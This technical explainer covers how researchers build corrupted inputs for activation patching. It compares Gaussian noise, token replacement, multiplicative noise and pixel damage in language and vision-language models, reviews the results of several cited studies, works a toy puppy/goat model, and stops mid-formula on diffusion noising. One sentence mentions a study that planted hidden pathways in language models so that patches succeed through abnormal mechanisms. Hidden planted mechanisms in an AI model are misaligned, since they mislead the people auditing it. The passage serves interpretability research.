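# Constructing corrupted and counterfactual images for activation patching

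## What the corrupted run does in activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its internal states, called activations. Then she runs it on a different input and, partway through, replaces a few of the new activations with the saved ones. If the output moves back towards the first output, the saved activations carry information that the output depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, and researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

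Every activation patching result is relative to a corrupted input, which researchers have to construct. For text, a fairly natural method is to swap a key word for a similar one, so that a sentence about the Eiffel Tower becomes a sentence about the Colosseum. Photographs have no key word to swap, and people who patch models that take images have used random noise, blur, a second photograph, photographs edited by generative models, pictures with an object removed or mirrored, and sometimes the same picture with a different question. In language models, where researchers first compared such choices, patching with two reasonable corruptions can pick out different parts of the same network.

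### The three runs

The networks studied are mostly transformers. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives each candidate next token a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

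In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used three runs, in the form that most later work follows, to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. In the clean run, they gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and saved its internal states. In the corrupted run, they gave it the same prompt but added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so that the model would probably get the answer wrong. In the last run, which later authors call the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the internal state at one layer and one token to its clean value, then let the model compute the rest. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where restoring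 a single clean state helps to recover the answer.

Meng and colleagues scored the runs by P, the probability of the right answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average (the total effect). Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points (the indirect effect). Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of the damage that the restored state repairs, here a little under half.

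The main alternative to probability is the logit difference, which needs a wrong answer to compare against. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define it and scale it as follows:

LD = logit(right answer) − logit(chosen wrong answer)

patching effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means full recovery. Values can fall below 0 when restoring a component moves the output further from the right answer. The argument for measuring logits rather than probabilities is that each component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so it can easily shift a logit by a fixed amount, but the effect of that shift on the probability depends on everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that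 a component adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level.

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting corrupted states into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring clean states "denoising" and inserting corrupted ones "noising", though neither requires random noise. The two directions can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the answer only if it gets the right signal from both A and B. Restoring either one alone in a corrupted run does not recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring either one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one does not break it. Denoising therefore tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether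 it is necessary to keep it.

How much the two patching directions disagree depends on the corrupted input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the two directions estimate different quantities. The gap between them is an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on what passes through the rest of the network. The distance between the clean and corrupted states limits the size of this term. The researchers ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both directions on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names, and 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated names.

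### From a picture to visual tokens

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and produces text or, in some designs, a score for how well the two match. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for LLaVA 1.5, which interpretability researchers often use because its design is simple. The image is made square, resized to 336 pixels a side and cut into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. An image encoder called CLIP turns each patch into a vector, and a small adapter network maps each vector into the language model's word embedding space. The resulting 576 vectors are the visual tokens. The language model receives them followed by the tokens of the question. Each visual token is then a position in the sequence like any word, so a researcher can save, corrupt or restore it.

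Other models vary the scheme. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes how InternVL-3.5 cuts an image into several tiles, adds a small version of the whole image, and merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one, which leaves 16 by 16 tokens per tile. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence and brings in visual information through cross-attention layers, which make up 8 of its 40 layers.

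There are at least two places to corrupt an image. One is the pixels, before the encoder. Every patch can draw on every other in the encoder, so a smudge in one corner may alter many of the 576 tokens. The other is the visual tokens, after the encoder, where changing one token leaves the rest as they were. In practice, much of the information about an object still stays near its own patches. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, with an average token, LLaVA left out of its descriptions 72% of the objects it had mentioned before. Replacing a similar number of random tokens had much less effect.

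The three runs need little adjustment to work on vision-language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2023 study by Palit and colleagues among the works that used them this way. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a certain object was in a picture. They added noise at three times the standard deviation to all the visual tokens, restored one component at a time, and scored the result by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. This is the method of Meng and colleagues, except that the noise is added to the visual tokens instead of the subject's name and the score is different.

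### What a corruption has to do

A corrupted input has to change the model's answer. If the model still answers correctly, there is nothing to restore, and the scaled patching effect divides by a number close to zero. Noise that is too weak causes this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda report that GPT-2 can recover the correct completion if the noise is only slightly weaker than the level Meng and colleagues used. By contrast, Liu and colleagues chose a noise level that reduced their five models' accuracy to chance.

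The corrupted run also has to remove the information under study, which is hard to guarantee with images. If the keyboard on a desk is covered, a model may still mention a keyboard, since desks with monitors tend to have one. Neo and colleagues masked the object with noise and kept only the images where the model named the object in the original but not in the masked copy. Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased the object, had a generative model fill in the background, and applied the same filter. The filter makes the experiment cleaner, but it leaves only images whose surroundings give few clues to the object, so the results are shown only for that kind of image.

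The corrupted input has to change only the feature under study, because patching picks up whatever differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model represents the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Neither will reveal the parts that recognise a statement about a location, since the clean and corrupted prompts both contain one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, swaps either the letter of the correct option or its content, and remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

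Flipping a photograph left to right comes close to meeting all of these demands, but only for a narrow kind of question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses questions whose answer is "left" or "right", mirrors the picture, swaps the answer, and keeps the pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. The mirrored picture contains the same objects at the same size, and they are about equally hard to recognise. Most questions about pictures have no such edit, and for those the demands conflict. For example, noise strong enough to hide a puppy also hides the grass, the lighting and any sign of an animal.

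### A model with three features

A made-up model, small enough to work by hand, shows how much hangs on this. Let it choose between "puppy" and "goat", and let three internal features decide the matter. A is 1 when an animal is present, P is 1 when the animal looks like a puppy, and G is 1 when it looks like a goat. The logits are

logit(puppy) = 3A + 2P

logit(goat) = 3A + 2G

The clean photograph shows a puppy, so A = 1, P = 1 and G = 0, and the logits are 5 for "puppy" and 3 for "goat". Heavy noise sets all three features to 0, and both logits with them. A photograph of a goat gives A = 1, P = 0 and G = 1, with logits of 3 and 5. Restoring one feature at a time to its clean value, and scaling so that 1 is full recovery, gives these patching effects:

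| Score | Corrupted input | Restore A | Restore P | Restore G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit(puppy) | noise | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| logit(puppy) | goat photograph | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| logit difference | noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| logit difference | goat photograph | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, noise lowers logit(puppy) from 5 to 0, and restoring A raises it to 3, three fifths of the way back. With the goat photograph, logit(puppy) falls only to 3. The photograph leaves A unchanged, so restoring A has no effect, and P accounts for the whole gap. A researcher who used noise and logit(puppy) would report the animal detector as the most important part of this model, but one who used the goat photograph would not detect its contribution.

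Both are right. One has found the states that distinguish a picture of a puppy from no recognisable picture, and the other has found the states that distinguish a puppy from a goat. Using the logit difference as the metric changes the results again. A contributes equally to both logits, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, even under noise, which doesn't control for A by itself. With the goat photograph, patching G now recovers half of the logit difference, because removing the evidence for a goat increases the difference as much as restoring the evidence for a puppy. With noise, patching G recovers nothing, because G is 0 in both runs. The corruption and the metric together define the question, so each of the four rows is a correct answer to a slightly different question.

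The toy example also shows a weakness of the logit difference that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. Setting all three features to 0 in the goat run breaks the model, yet it raises the logit difference from −2 to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.5, the same score that P gets, although it restores no information about puppies. Checking logit(puppy) alone reveals the problem, because it drops from 3 to 0.

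The effects of A and P don't add on probabilities, because of the softmax. Suppose the model has a third possible answer, "car", whose logit stays at 0. The probability of "puppy" is then 0.88 in the clean run and 0.33 under noise. Restoring A recovers 0.28 of that gap and restoring P recovers 0.84, which sum to more than the whole gap. Inserting the noised A into the clean run opens only 0.16 of the gap, compared with the 0.28 recovered by restoring A. On the logits, the two directions agree exactly because the effects of A and P add, which makes the interaction term of Vaidyanathan and colleagues zero.

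Real networks raise the same difficulty as feature A. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a tiny transformer that earlier researchers had compiled from a known program, so the right answer was available. One connection in it carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Overwriting that connection with zeros breaks the program, which implies that the connection belongs to the circuit, the set of parts that perform the task. But overwriting it with states from another input changes nothing, which implies that it doesn't belong. Three automatic search methods, all of which used states from other inputs, had looked imperfect when earlier researchers scored them against the circuit defined by overwriting with zeros. Miller and colleagues adjusted the methods to work on single connections and scored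 them against the circuit defined by overwriting with states from other inputs, and all three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which circuit is correct until someone has specified how the overwriting works.

### Noise against word swaps in language models

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of corruptions, testing the Gaussian noise of Meng and colleagues against symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key word for a related one with the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The replacement produces an ordinary sentence with its own definite answer, "Rome". Noise produces no such answer, so to compute a logit difference under noise, they had to use the replacement's answer as the wrong answer.

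Zhang and Nanda first retested Meng and colleagues' result on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted the subject either by adding noise or by replacing it with the subject of the paired prompt. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, as it had when Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the middle layers. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out. The noise peak was two to five times higher than the replacement peak, depending on how many layers they restored together.

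Zhang and Nanda's other main test used the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand the circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for these sentences, so it is possible to tell when a result looks odd. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" across 500 prompts, either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its patching effect was two standard deviations from the average. For every metric they tried, the set of detected heads differed between the two corruptions.

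How much the results differ between noise and replacement depends on the metric. With the logit difference, patching with noise found the same seven heads as replacement plus one more. With probability, it missed two heads that replacement had found and added three others. One of the three works against the correct name, and its detection is largely a product of the metric. Replacement already lowers the probability of the correct name to 0.03, which leaves a harmful head almost no room to lower it further, while under noise the probability is 0.13. Another of the three, head 10 in the first layer, helps the circuit on normal text by detecting that a name has occurred before, but under noise it came out as harmful. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which makes sense because the head receives the noisy embedding directly.

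Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise not only deletes information but also pushes the model's internal states off distribution, making them unlike those seen in training. They tested this on the name movers, heads that act at the end of the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to. On clean text, these heads place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacement keeps that pattern but swaps the roles of the two names. Noise spreads the attention out, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

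By itself, this is weaker evidence than it may look. With the repeated "John" corrupted, nothing in the sentence indicates which of the two names should come next, so a circuit working normally might split its attention evenly between them. Still, the two shares add up to 0.47, less than the correct name alone receives on clean text, so some of the attention has gone elsewhere.

The restoration experiment is stronger evidence that noise does more than delete one fact. Another group of heads, the S-inhibition heads, largely determines where the name movers attend. When Zhang and Nanda restored that group's clean outputs, the scaled logit difference recovered fully after a replacement, to 1.04, but reached only 0.49 after noise. If noise had deleted one fact and left the rest of the computation intact, restoring the fact at these heads should have worked about as well in both cases. Zhang and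 Nanda speculate that noise also sends corrupted information to the name movers by other routes, and they call their evidence tentative.

Their other results do not all favor replacement. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did on addition and subtraction, but the two corruptions nearly matched on multiplication. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year, noise gave scattered results that shared little with earlier findings, whereas replacement recovered several heads that others had found by more elaborate methods. The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed at least two of the three name movers, whichever method they used. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead found all three in most cases, but no longer detected the S-inhibition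 heads.

Beside their comparison of peaks, Zhang and Nanda write that they do not claim the results from noise are "illusory or overly inflated", citing the arithmetic results as a reason for restraint. In their later recommendations, they say that noise could "conceivably" produce unreliable or illusory results. These remarks are compatible because a higher peak under noise might be an artefact, or it might arise because noise tests a broader question, as with the animal detector in the toy model. The height of the peak does not show which explanation is right. The failed repair of the name movers points towards an artefact, but only in one circuit of one small model. Later work extends the concern beyond noise. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push states off distribution,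 sometimes harmlessly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models to show how a patch can succeed through a mechanism that normal inputs never use.

They advised using replacement whenever possible and considering noise when the tokens do not align or no analogous token exists. Photographs seem to fall under that exception. LLaVA turns any photograph into 576 tokens, so the lengths match, but the content at each position does not. The two-hundredth token may cover a puppy's ear in one picture and a patch of grass in the next, so restoring it puts the activation for an ear at a position that covers grass.

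## Random noise on image embeddings

Adding random noise to the clean image's embeddings avoids the alignment problem. Each token covers the same patch in the clean and corrupted runs, and no second image is needed. The researchers who first applied activation patching to vision-language models therefore adopted the method of Meng and colleagues, who had tested it only on text.

Meng and colleagues measured σ, the standard deviation of the embeddings, across a body of text, and drew the 3σ noise ten times for each prompt. The noise cut GPT-2 XL's average probability for the correct word from 27.0% to 8.47%. For two larger models, they adjusted the noise level to the size of those models' embeddings.

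They then varied the noise. At 1σ, the average total effect was so small that they could hardly detect the effect of restoring any state. They also tried uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, so that the noise itself resembles a word vector. Both did less damage than the original noise, but enough for tracing. When they also corrupted the token after the subject's name, the effects shrank somewhat but stayed concentrated at the last token of the name. They concluded that causal tracing is robust to the choice of noise.

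These checks also show that a multiple of σ is a poor measure of how much information the noise destroys. The covariance-matched noise worked, although it has about the same overall spread as the 1σ noise that failed. This is either because its non-zero mean shifts every embedding the same way, or because it falls along the directions in which real embeddings differ, where it does more harm. All the checks only replace one kind of noise with another. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with a real alternative subject, the peak in the middle layers mostly flattened.

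### Noise on BLIP

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. The tool was built for BLIP, which receives image information through cross-attention, whereas LLaVA puts visual tokens into the text sequence. BLIP's image encoder produces 577 vectors. A question encoder with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, processes the question while attending to these vectors. An answer decoder, also with twelve layers, uses the resulting question vectors to generate a one-word answer.

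They corrupted the image vectors on their way from the image encoder to the question encoder, and they multiplied where Meng and colleagues had added:

corrupted embedding = ε × clean embedding, with ε drawn from N(1, ν)

Here N(1, ν) is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν, and ε = 1 leaves the embedding unchanged. The product equals the clean embedding plus (ε − 1) times the clean embedding, so the noise is proportional to the clean values, and entries near zero stay near zero while large entries get large noise. At ν = 5, the value they chose, ε is negative about 42% of the time, so the corruption often flips signs as well as changing sizes.

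It is unclear how thoroughly this destroys a picture, because Palit and colleagues' description fits two procedures. They write that they sample "a single instance of noise" for each image and multiply it into every patch's embedding. If that instance is one number, all the embeddings are scaled by the same factor, possibly with their signs flipped. The pattern of differences between patches then stays intact, and BLIP fails because the scale is unusual. If the instance is a separate number for each entry, the result is much closer to ordinary noise.

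The questions came from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs and questions with one-word answers. BLIP answered 80.23% of the colour questions correctly, 26.30% of the location questions and 3.27% of the counting questions. The counting score was low largely because BLIP writes digits where the dataset spells out numbers. They therefore traced only colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?", with ten runs on each of 200 questions. They restored the state of one token after one layer at a time and measured recovery from the probability of the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

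In the question encoder, only the last layer, layer 11, made much difference, and it did so for every token. In the decoder, only layers 9 to 11 did. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the image and the question independently until the end, so that the image is irrelevant to the earlier layers. They also suggest that the final layers may instead override the earlier ones, which would still contribute weakly.

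BLIP's design makes the second reading plausible. If a researcher restores the state of the word "animal" after layer 5, layers 6 to 11 still attend to the noised image vectors and add corrupted information to the restored state. Layer 11 is the last layer that attends to the image, so a state restored after it reaches the decoder intact. The decoder has the same problem, because its layers keep attending to question vectors that are still mostly corrupt. Its last layers are also bound to score well, since restoring the final state at the position that produces the answer returns the clean output in any model. Palit and colleagues could therefore have obtained the same map whether BLIP works out the colour at layer 4 or doesn't use the image until layer 11. They suggest restoring the clean image at several points at once, which would help to distinguish these cases. Others later retested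 BLIP with matched photographs instead of noise.

Palit and colleagues chose ν = 5 after testing values from 0.1 to 30 and averaging the scaled recovery over all layers and tokens for each. This average fell unevenly as ν grew, dipping below zero at a few intermediate values and flattening at very large ones. They wanted noise strong enough that recovery is not trivial but weak enough that patching can still restore something. They leave open why more noise does not always do more harm, and why parts of the model differ in their sensitivity to it.

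One possible explanation is the score itself. When the noise barely changes the answer in a run, the scaled recovery divides by a number close to zero and can be very large, with either sign. A few such runs among ten could distort the average. The same division causes a problem at the zero-noise end of their curve. They fix the score there at 1 because a clean patch into a clean run changes nothing, but the formula gives 0/0. As the noise shrinks towards zero, a state that carries 40% of the effect should still score about 0.4.

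### Noise that no restored state could undo

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) tested the method of Meng and colleagues on LLaVA, where it seems to apply unchanged because the image is part of the token sequence. The test used factual questions about photographs, such as "Which city is this building located in?" for a picture of the Space Needle, so the model had to recognise the building and then recall the city. Basu, Grayson and colleagues added noise to all the visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture ("this building"), then restored MLP and attention outputs. This did not recover the answer, even when they restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

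Basu and colleagues think noise failed to pick out particular layers because it covered too many positions. Noising a subject's name usually affects fewer than five tokens, while noising an image affects all 576 visual tokens in LLaVA and all 729 in the study's other model, a multimodal version of Phi-2. When the researchers replaced words in the question instead, they did find particular layers.

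This kind of tracing restores one position at a time, which leaves 575 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens corrupt. If the evidence for the answer were spread evenly over the picture, one clean token would restore under 0.2% of it. The evidence is usually more concentrated than that. But when Neo and colleagues masked objects in LLaVA, they covered about 33 tokens for an object and its surroundings, and one token is only 3% of those.

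The tokens that stay corrupted also interfere with the restored ones. If the entries of a visual token centre on zero with standard deviation σ, adding noise at 3σ raises their variance from σ² to 10σ². Nine tenths of the variance is then noise, and the corrupted vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with the original. In models such as BLIP, every later layer attends to these vectors again, so a restored question word soon picks up noise too.

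Basu and colleagues made recovery harder still by corrupting the words "this building" along with the picture. If the model needs both, restoring either one alone does nothing. Even in Meng and colleagues' text-only experiment, which added noise only to the subject's name, restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten layers together.

In a later experiment, *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) damaged the pixels of an image, then restored the clean visual tokens a few at a time to count how many it takes to repair an answer. They ranked the tokens by an estimate of how much each pushes the model towards its clean answer. In LLaVA-1.5, right after the adapter, restoring the top 11 or so recovered half of the answers that restoring all 576 recovered. Restoring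 tokens in random order took about 126 to do the same. They chose pixel damage that lowers accuracy by roughly 15 points, far less than noise meant to hide the whole image would, so 11 is probably a low estimate for the case that Basu and colleagues faced.

Restoring one position at a time fails, but when Bhutani and colleagues restored the whole image block at the first layer they tested, 92–100% of the lost answers came back in each of seven models. The damage can therefore be reversed even when many positions are corrupted. This is necessarily true for noise on embeddings, because if only the visual tokens are corrupted, restoring all of them where the noise enters reproduces the clean run.

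### Five models where restoration worked

Two years after Basu and colleagues' failure, Liu and colleagues added noise at 3σ to every visual token and found usable effects. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and two sizes of InternVL3. They computed σ for each image from its clean visual tokens and added the noise before the first layer of the language model. The questions came from the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in the image. In this part, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside what the image does show. Answering "yes" about an absent object is a hallucination.

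They restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time and computed the indirect and total effects as Meng and colleagues had, but used the logit difference Δ between the correct and incorrect answers instead of a probability. They used the total effect to put samples on a common scale. They ran 1,000 samples per model, split them by whether the model had correctly said "no" about an absent object or had hallucinated it, and compared each sublayer's indirect effect between the two groups. They kept a sublayer if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests and had a Cohen's d (the gap between the group means divided by their spread) above 0.3. They call the sublayers with larger effects on correct answers the visual grounding pathway and those with larger effects on hallucinations the hallucination pathway.

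The table shows the results for each model. The average effects are for the grounding sublayers. For correct answers, the last column is the size of the effect of restoring all these sublayers together, divided by the sum of the sizes of their separate effects.

| Model | Sublayers kept | Grounding / hallucination | Average effect, correct answers | Average effect, hallucinations | Joint ÷ summed |
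|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26 of 72 | 14 / 12 | +1.59 | −1.08 | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48 of 64 | 18 / 30 | +0.51 | −0.31 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 31 of 80 | 11 / 20 | +0.13 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27 of 56 | 21 / 6 | +0.83 | −0.31 | 0.37 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45 of 96 | 29 / 16 | +0.67 | −0.28 | 0.19 |

In LLaVA, three quarters of the sublayers passed, which is weak localization. In the other models, the share is about a third to a half. The grounding sublayers are mostly in the middle and late layers, and the hallucination sublayers are mostly in the early layers and at both ends of the network.

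Liu and colleagues most emphasize the change of sign between the two columns of effects. On hallucinated answers, restoring a grounding sublayer pushes the model away from the truth, and they infer that the grounding states have become tied to the model's non-visual guess. However, the scoring would produce a flip like this without any such change. When a model hallucinates, its clean run already prefers the wrong answer, so Δ(clean) is negative, and restoring any state that carries the clean run's decision will lower Δ, as they acknowledge. A sublayer that faithfully passed on the earlier layers' decision would therefore flip too.

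They also asked whether the sublayers in a pathway duplicate one another. For a pathway P made of components C₁ to Cₖ, they compared the joint effect of restoring everything in P with the separate effects:

interaction = IE(P) − Σ IE(Cᵢ)

MagDiff = |IE(P)| − Σ |IE(Cᵢ)|

Here IE is the indirect effect. If several components carry the same evidence, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because restoring all of them adds little to restoring one. The joint effect exceeds the sum if each component holds a fragment that is useless alone. Liu and colleagues rely on the second formula, MagDiff, because the signs of the separate effects vary. MagDiff was negative for every model, pathway and type of answer, with the joint effect between 0.07 and 0.69 of the summed sizes of the separate effects, and a mean of 0.32. They interpret this as strong redundancy.

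A negative MagDiff does not by itself show redundancy, because MagDiff is also negative when components of mixed sign simply add. Effects of +1, +1 and −1 add up to 1, but their sizes sum to 3, which gives a ratio of 0.33 with no duplication. If a share f of equally large effects were positive, plain addition would give a ratio of |2f − 1|. In Llama-3.2-Vision, 61% of the grounding effects on correct answers were positive, so plain addition predicts 0.22, which matches the measured value. For LLaVA, at 68%, it predicts 0.36, and the measured value was 0.38. For Qwen3-VL it predicts 0.66, but the measured value was 0.37, so the components there probably do overlap. This is only a rough check because real effects are not equally large, but it suggests that redundancy remains unproven in at least two of the five models.

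The best evidence that the noise method identified real hallucination sublayers comes from a test without noise. Liu and colleagues took ordinary pictures and scaled the outputs of these sublayers down to a quarter or a half of their normal size. Llama-3.2-Vision's hallucination rate fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, and its accuracy dropped by 0.2 points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen sublayers did not reduce hallucinations in the three models where they tried it. The evidence from LLaVA is weaker. Scaling down all 30 of its hallucination sublayers lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they scaled down only the ten strongest, and the hallucination rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a change of perhaps four or five answers. Deleting the grounding sublayers reduced every model to chance performance, but deleting any 11 to 29 sublayers might do that, whatever their function.

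### Why one experiment failed and the other worked

The two studies corrupted almost the same thing, so the explanation probably lies in what they restored and how they scored it.

Basu and colleagues restored one token position at a time. The formulas of Liu and colleagues specify a layer and a type of sublayer but no position, which suggests that they restored the sublayer's output at every position, including all the visual tokens. This would avoid leaving the other 575 visual tokens corrupted. The restored output also comes from a clean run, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, in denoising generally, a component patched in a late layer already reflects clean versions of every earlier layer. Restoring one attention sublayer in the middle of the network can therefore give the last token, in a single step, much of what the clean model had computed about the image.

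The choice of score matters nearly as much. Basu and colleagues measured the probability of one answer among all the words the model might produce. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.0001 and a restored state raises its logit by 2, the probability rises only to about 0.0007, a change too small to see on a heat map. Liu and colleagues, who used a logit difference, would record the same change as an effect of 2. Their yes-or-no questions also help, because each one supplies the wrong answer that a logit difference needs.

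The questions also differ in how much the model has to get right. It can tell whether there is a dog in the picture from the picture alone, but to name the city "this building" is in, it has to recognise the building, link the phrase to it and recall a fact. Basu and colleagues had also corrupted the phrase.

The choice of models is the least convincing explanation. Liu and colleagues' models are newer, but one is a LLaVA of the same size with a different language model, and it had the largest number of significant sublayers of the five.

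Finally, the two studies used different criteria for success. Basu and colleagues looked for a state that brings the answer back. Liu and colleagues needed only a detectable difference between two groups over a thousand samples, and in Llama-3.2-Vision the average grounding effect was 0.13 of a logit. A heat map of single-position effects that small would probably look empty. Nobody has run both designs on one model with the same questions, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes. A researcher could most easily test the position and the score by rerunning the Space Needle questions with whole sublayers restored and a logit difference as the score.

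### How much noise to add

Meng and colleagues chose noise of three standard deviations (3σ) for the few tokens of a name, and there is no particular reason to expect that strength to suit an image. Independent noise partly cancels when a model averages over tokens. Averaged over 576 tokens, 3σ noise shrinks by a factor of √576 = 24, to about 0.13σ. Information that all the visual tokens share, such as the general look of a scene, could therefore survive the corruption, while a detail confined to three or four tokens would not. A given model may not average in this way, so the noise strength needs to be checked for each model and task.

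Liu and colleagues checked that their noise brought all five models down to chance, which is 50% on these questions. That is better than choosing the noise level by eye from a curve, as Palit and colleagues did, but a model scores 50% whether it guesses at random or answers "no" to everything. When Liu and colleagues deleted the grounding sublayers, four of the five models answered "no" to everything, with an accuracy of 0.50 and no hallucinations. If noise has the same effect, the corrupted run is strongly biased toward "no", and restoring a sublayer can produce a large indirect effect by undoing that bias, even if the sublayer carries no information about the object. Reporting how often the corrupted run answers "yes" would show whether noise has this effect.

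Repeating the whole localization at two or three noise levels would also help show whether the same components come out. Liu and colleagues repeated their selection with looser and stricter cut-offs for Cohen's d, and both pathways remained, but they reused the same patching results each time, so the noise stayed at 3σ. Noise levels are also hard to compare across papers. Palit and colleagues (ν = 5) multiply each entry by a random factor, Liu and colleagues' 3σ refers to the spread of one picture's tokens, and *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the pixels, before the image encoder runs.

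### What a noised picture can locate

Noise on all the visual tokens hides the whole scene, so restoring a state tests only whether that state carries any image information that helps with the answer. This makes noise a reasonable tool for finding where image information enters the text side of a model and by which layers it has arrived. Llama-3.2-Vision is a useful check because image information enters it only through its eight cross-attention layers. The strongest grounding component that Liu and colleagues found in it is the attention sublayer at layer 3, which is one of those eight.

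Adding random noise to the image embeddings can't show where a model handles a particular concept. When BLIP is asked the colour of an animal, for example, a state might matter because it encodes "brown", because it encodes that there is an animal for the question to refer to, or because it signals to the decoder that the image is usable. Noise destroys all three kinds of information, so restoring any of them helps, and the score doesn't show which one was restored.

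Liu and colleagues used noise that was no more selective than in other studies, but they recovered some of the missing precision by comparing its effects between correct answers and hallucinations. The comparison cancels out components that matter equally in both cases and leaves those whose importance changes when the model hallucinates. This is more specific than finding components that carry image information, but it still concerns errors about absent objects in general and does not distinguish a missing dog from a missing chair. Distinguishing them requires a corrupted run that changes only the object and keeps the rest of the scene.

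## Noise and blur on pixels

A researcher can also corrupt the picture itself, before the image encoder runs. The encoder, a network trained on photographs, may filter out some of the damage or respond to it as if it were texture. Liu and colleagues added noise after the encoder, so their language models received vectors that perhaps no picture would produce. With noise on pixels, the language model receives the encoder's output for a real but unusual picture.

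### Three ways to damage a picture

The simplest pixel corruption adds independent random noise. With pixel values x between 0 and 1, the formula is

x′ = clip(x + ση), with η drawn from N(0, 1) for every pixel and colour channel

where clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The strength σ varies widely in practice. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on making image classifiers resistant to noise, tests nine levels from 0.08 to 1.20. *DISTRACT* (2026), which damages video frames, draws η once per frame and changes only σ, so that two strengths differ in dose and not in the particular noise. Patching studies that compare strengths could do the same.

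The second kind comes from denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPMs), image generators that learn to remove noise in small steps. To train them, researchers noise a picture x₀, usually scaled to run from −1 to 1, by

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

ᾱ_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − β_t)

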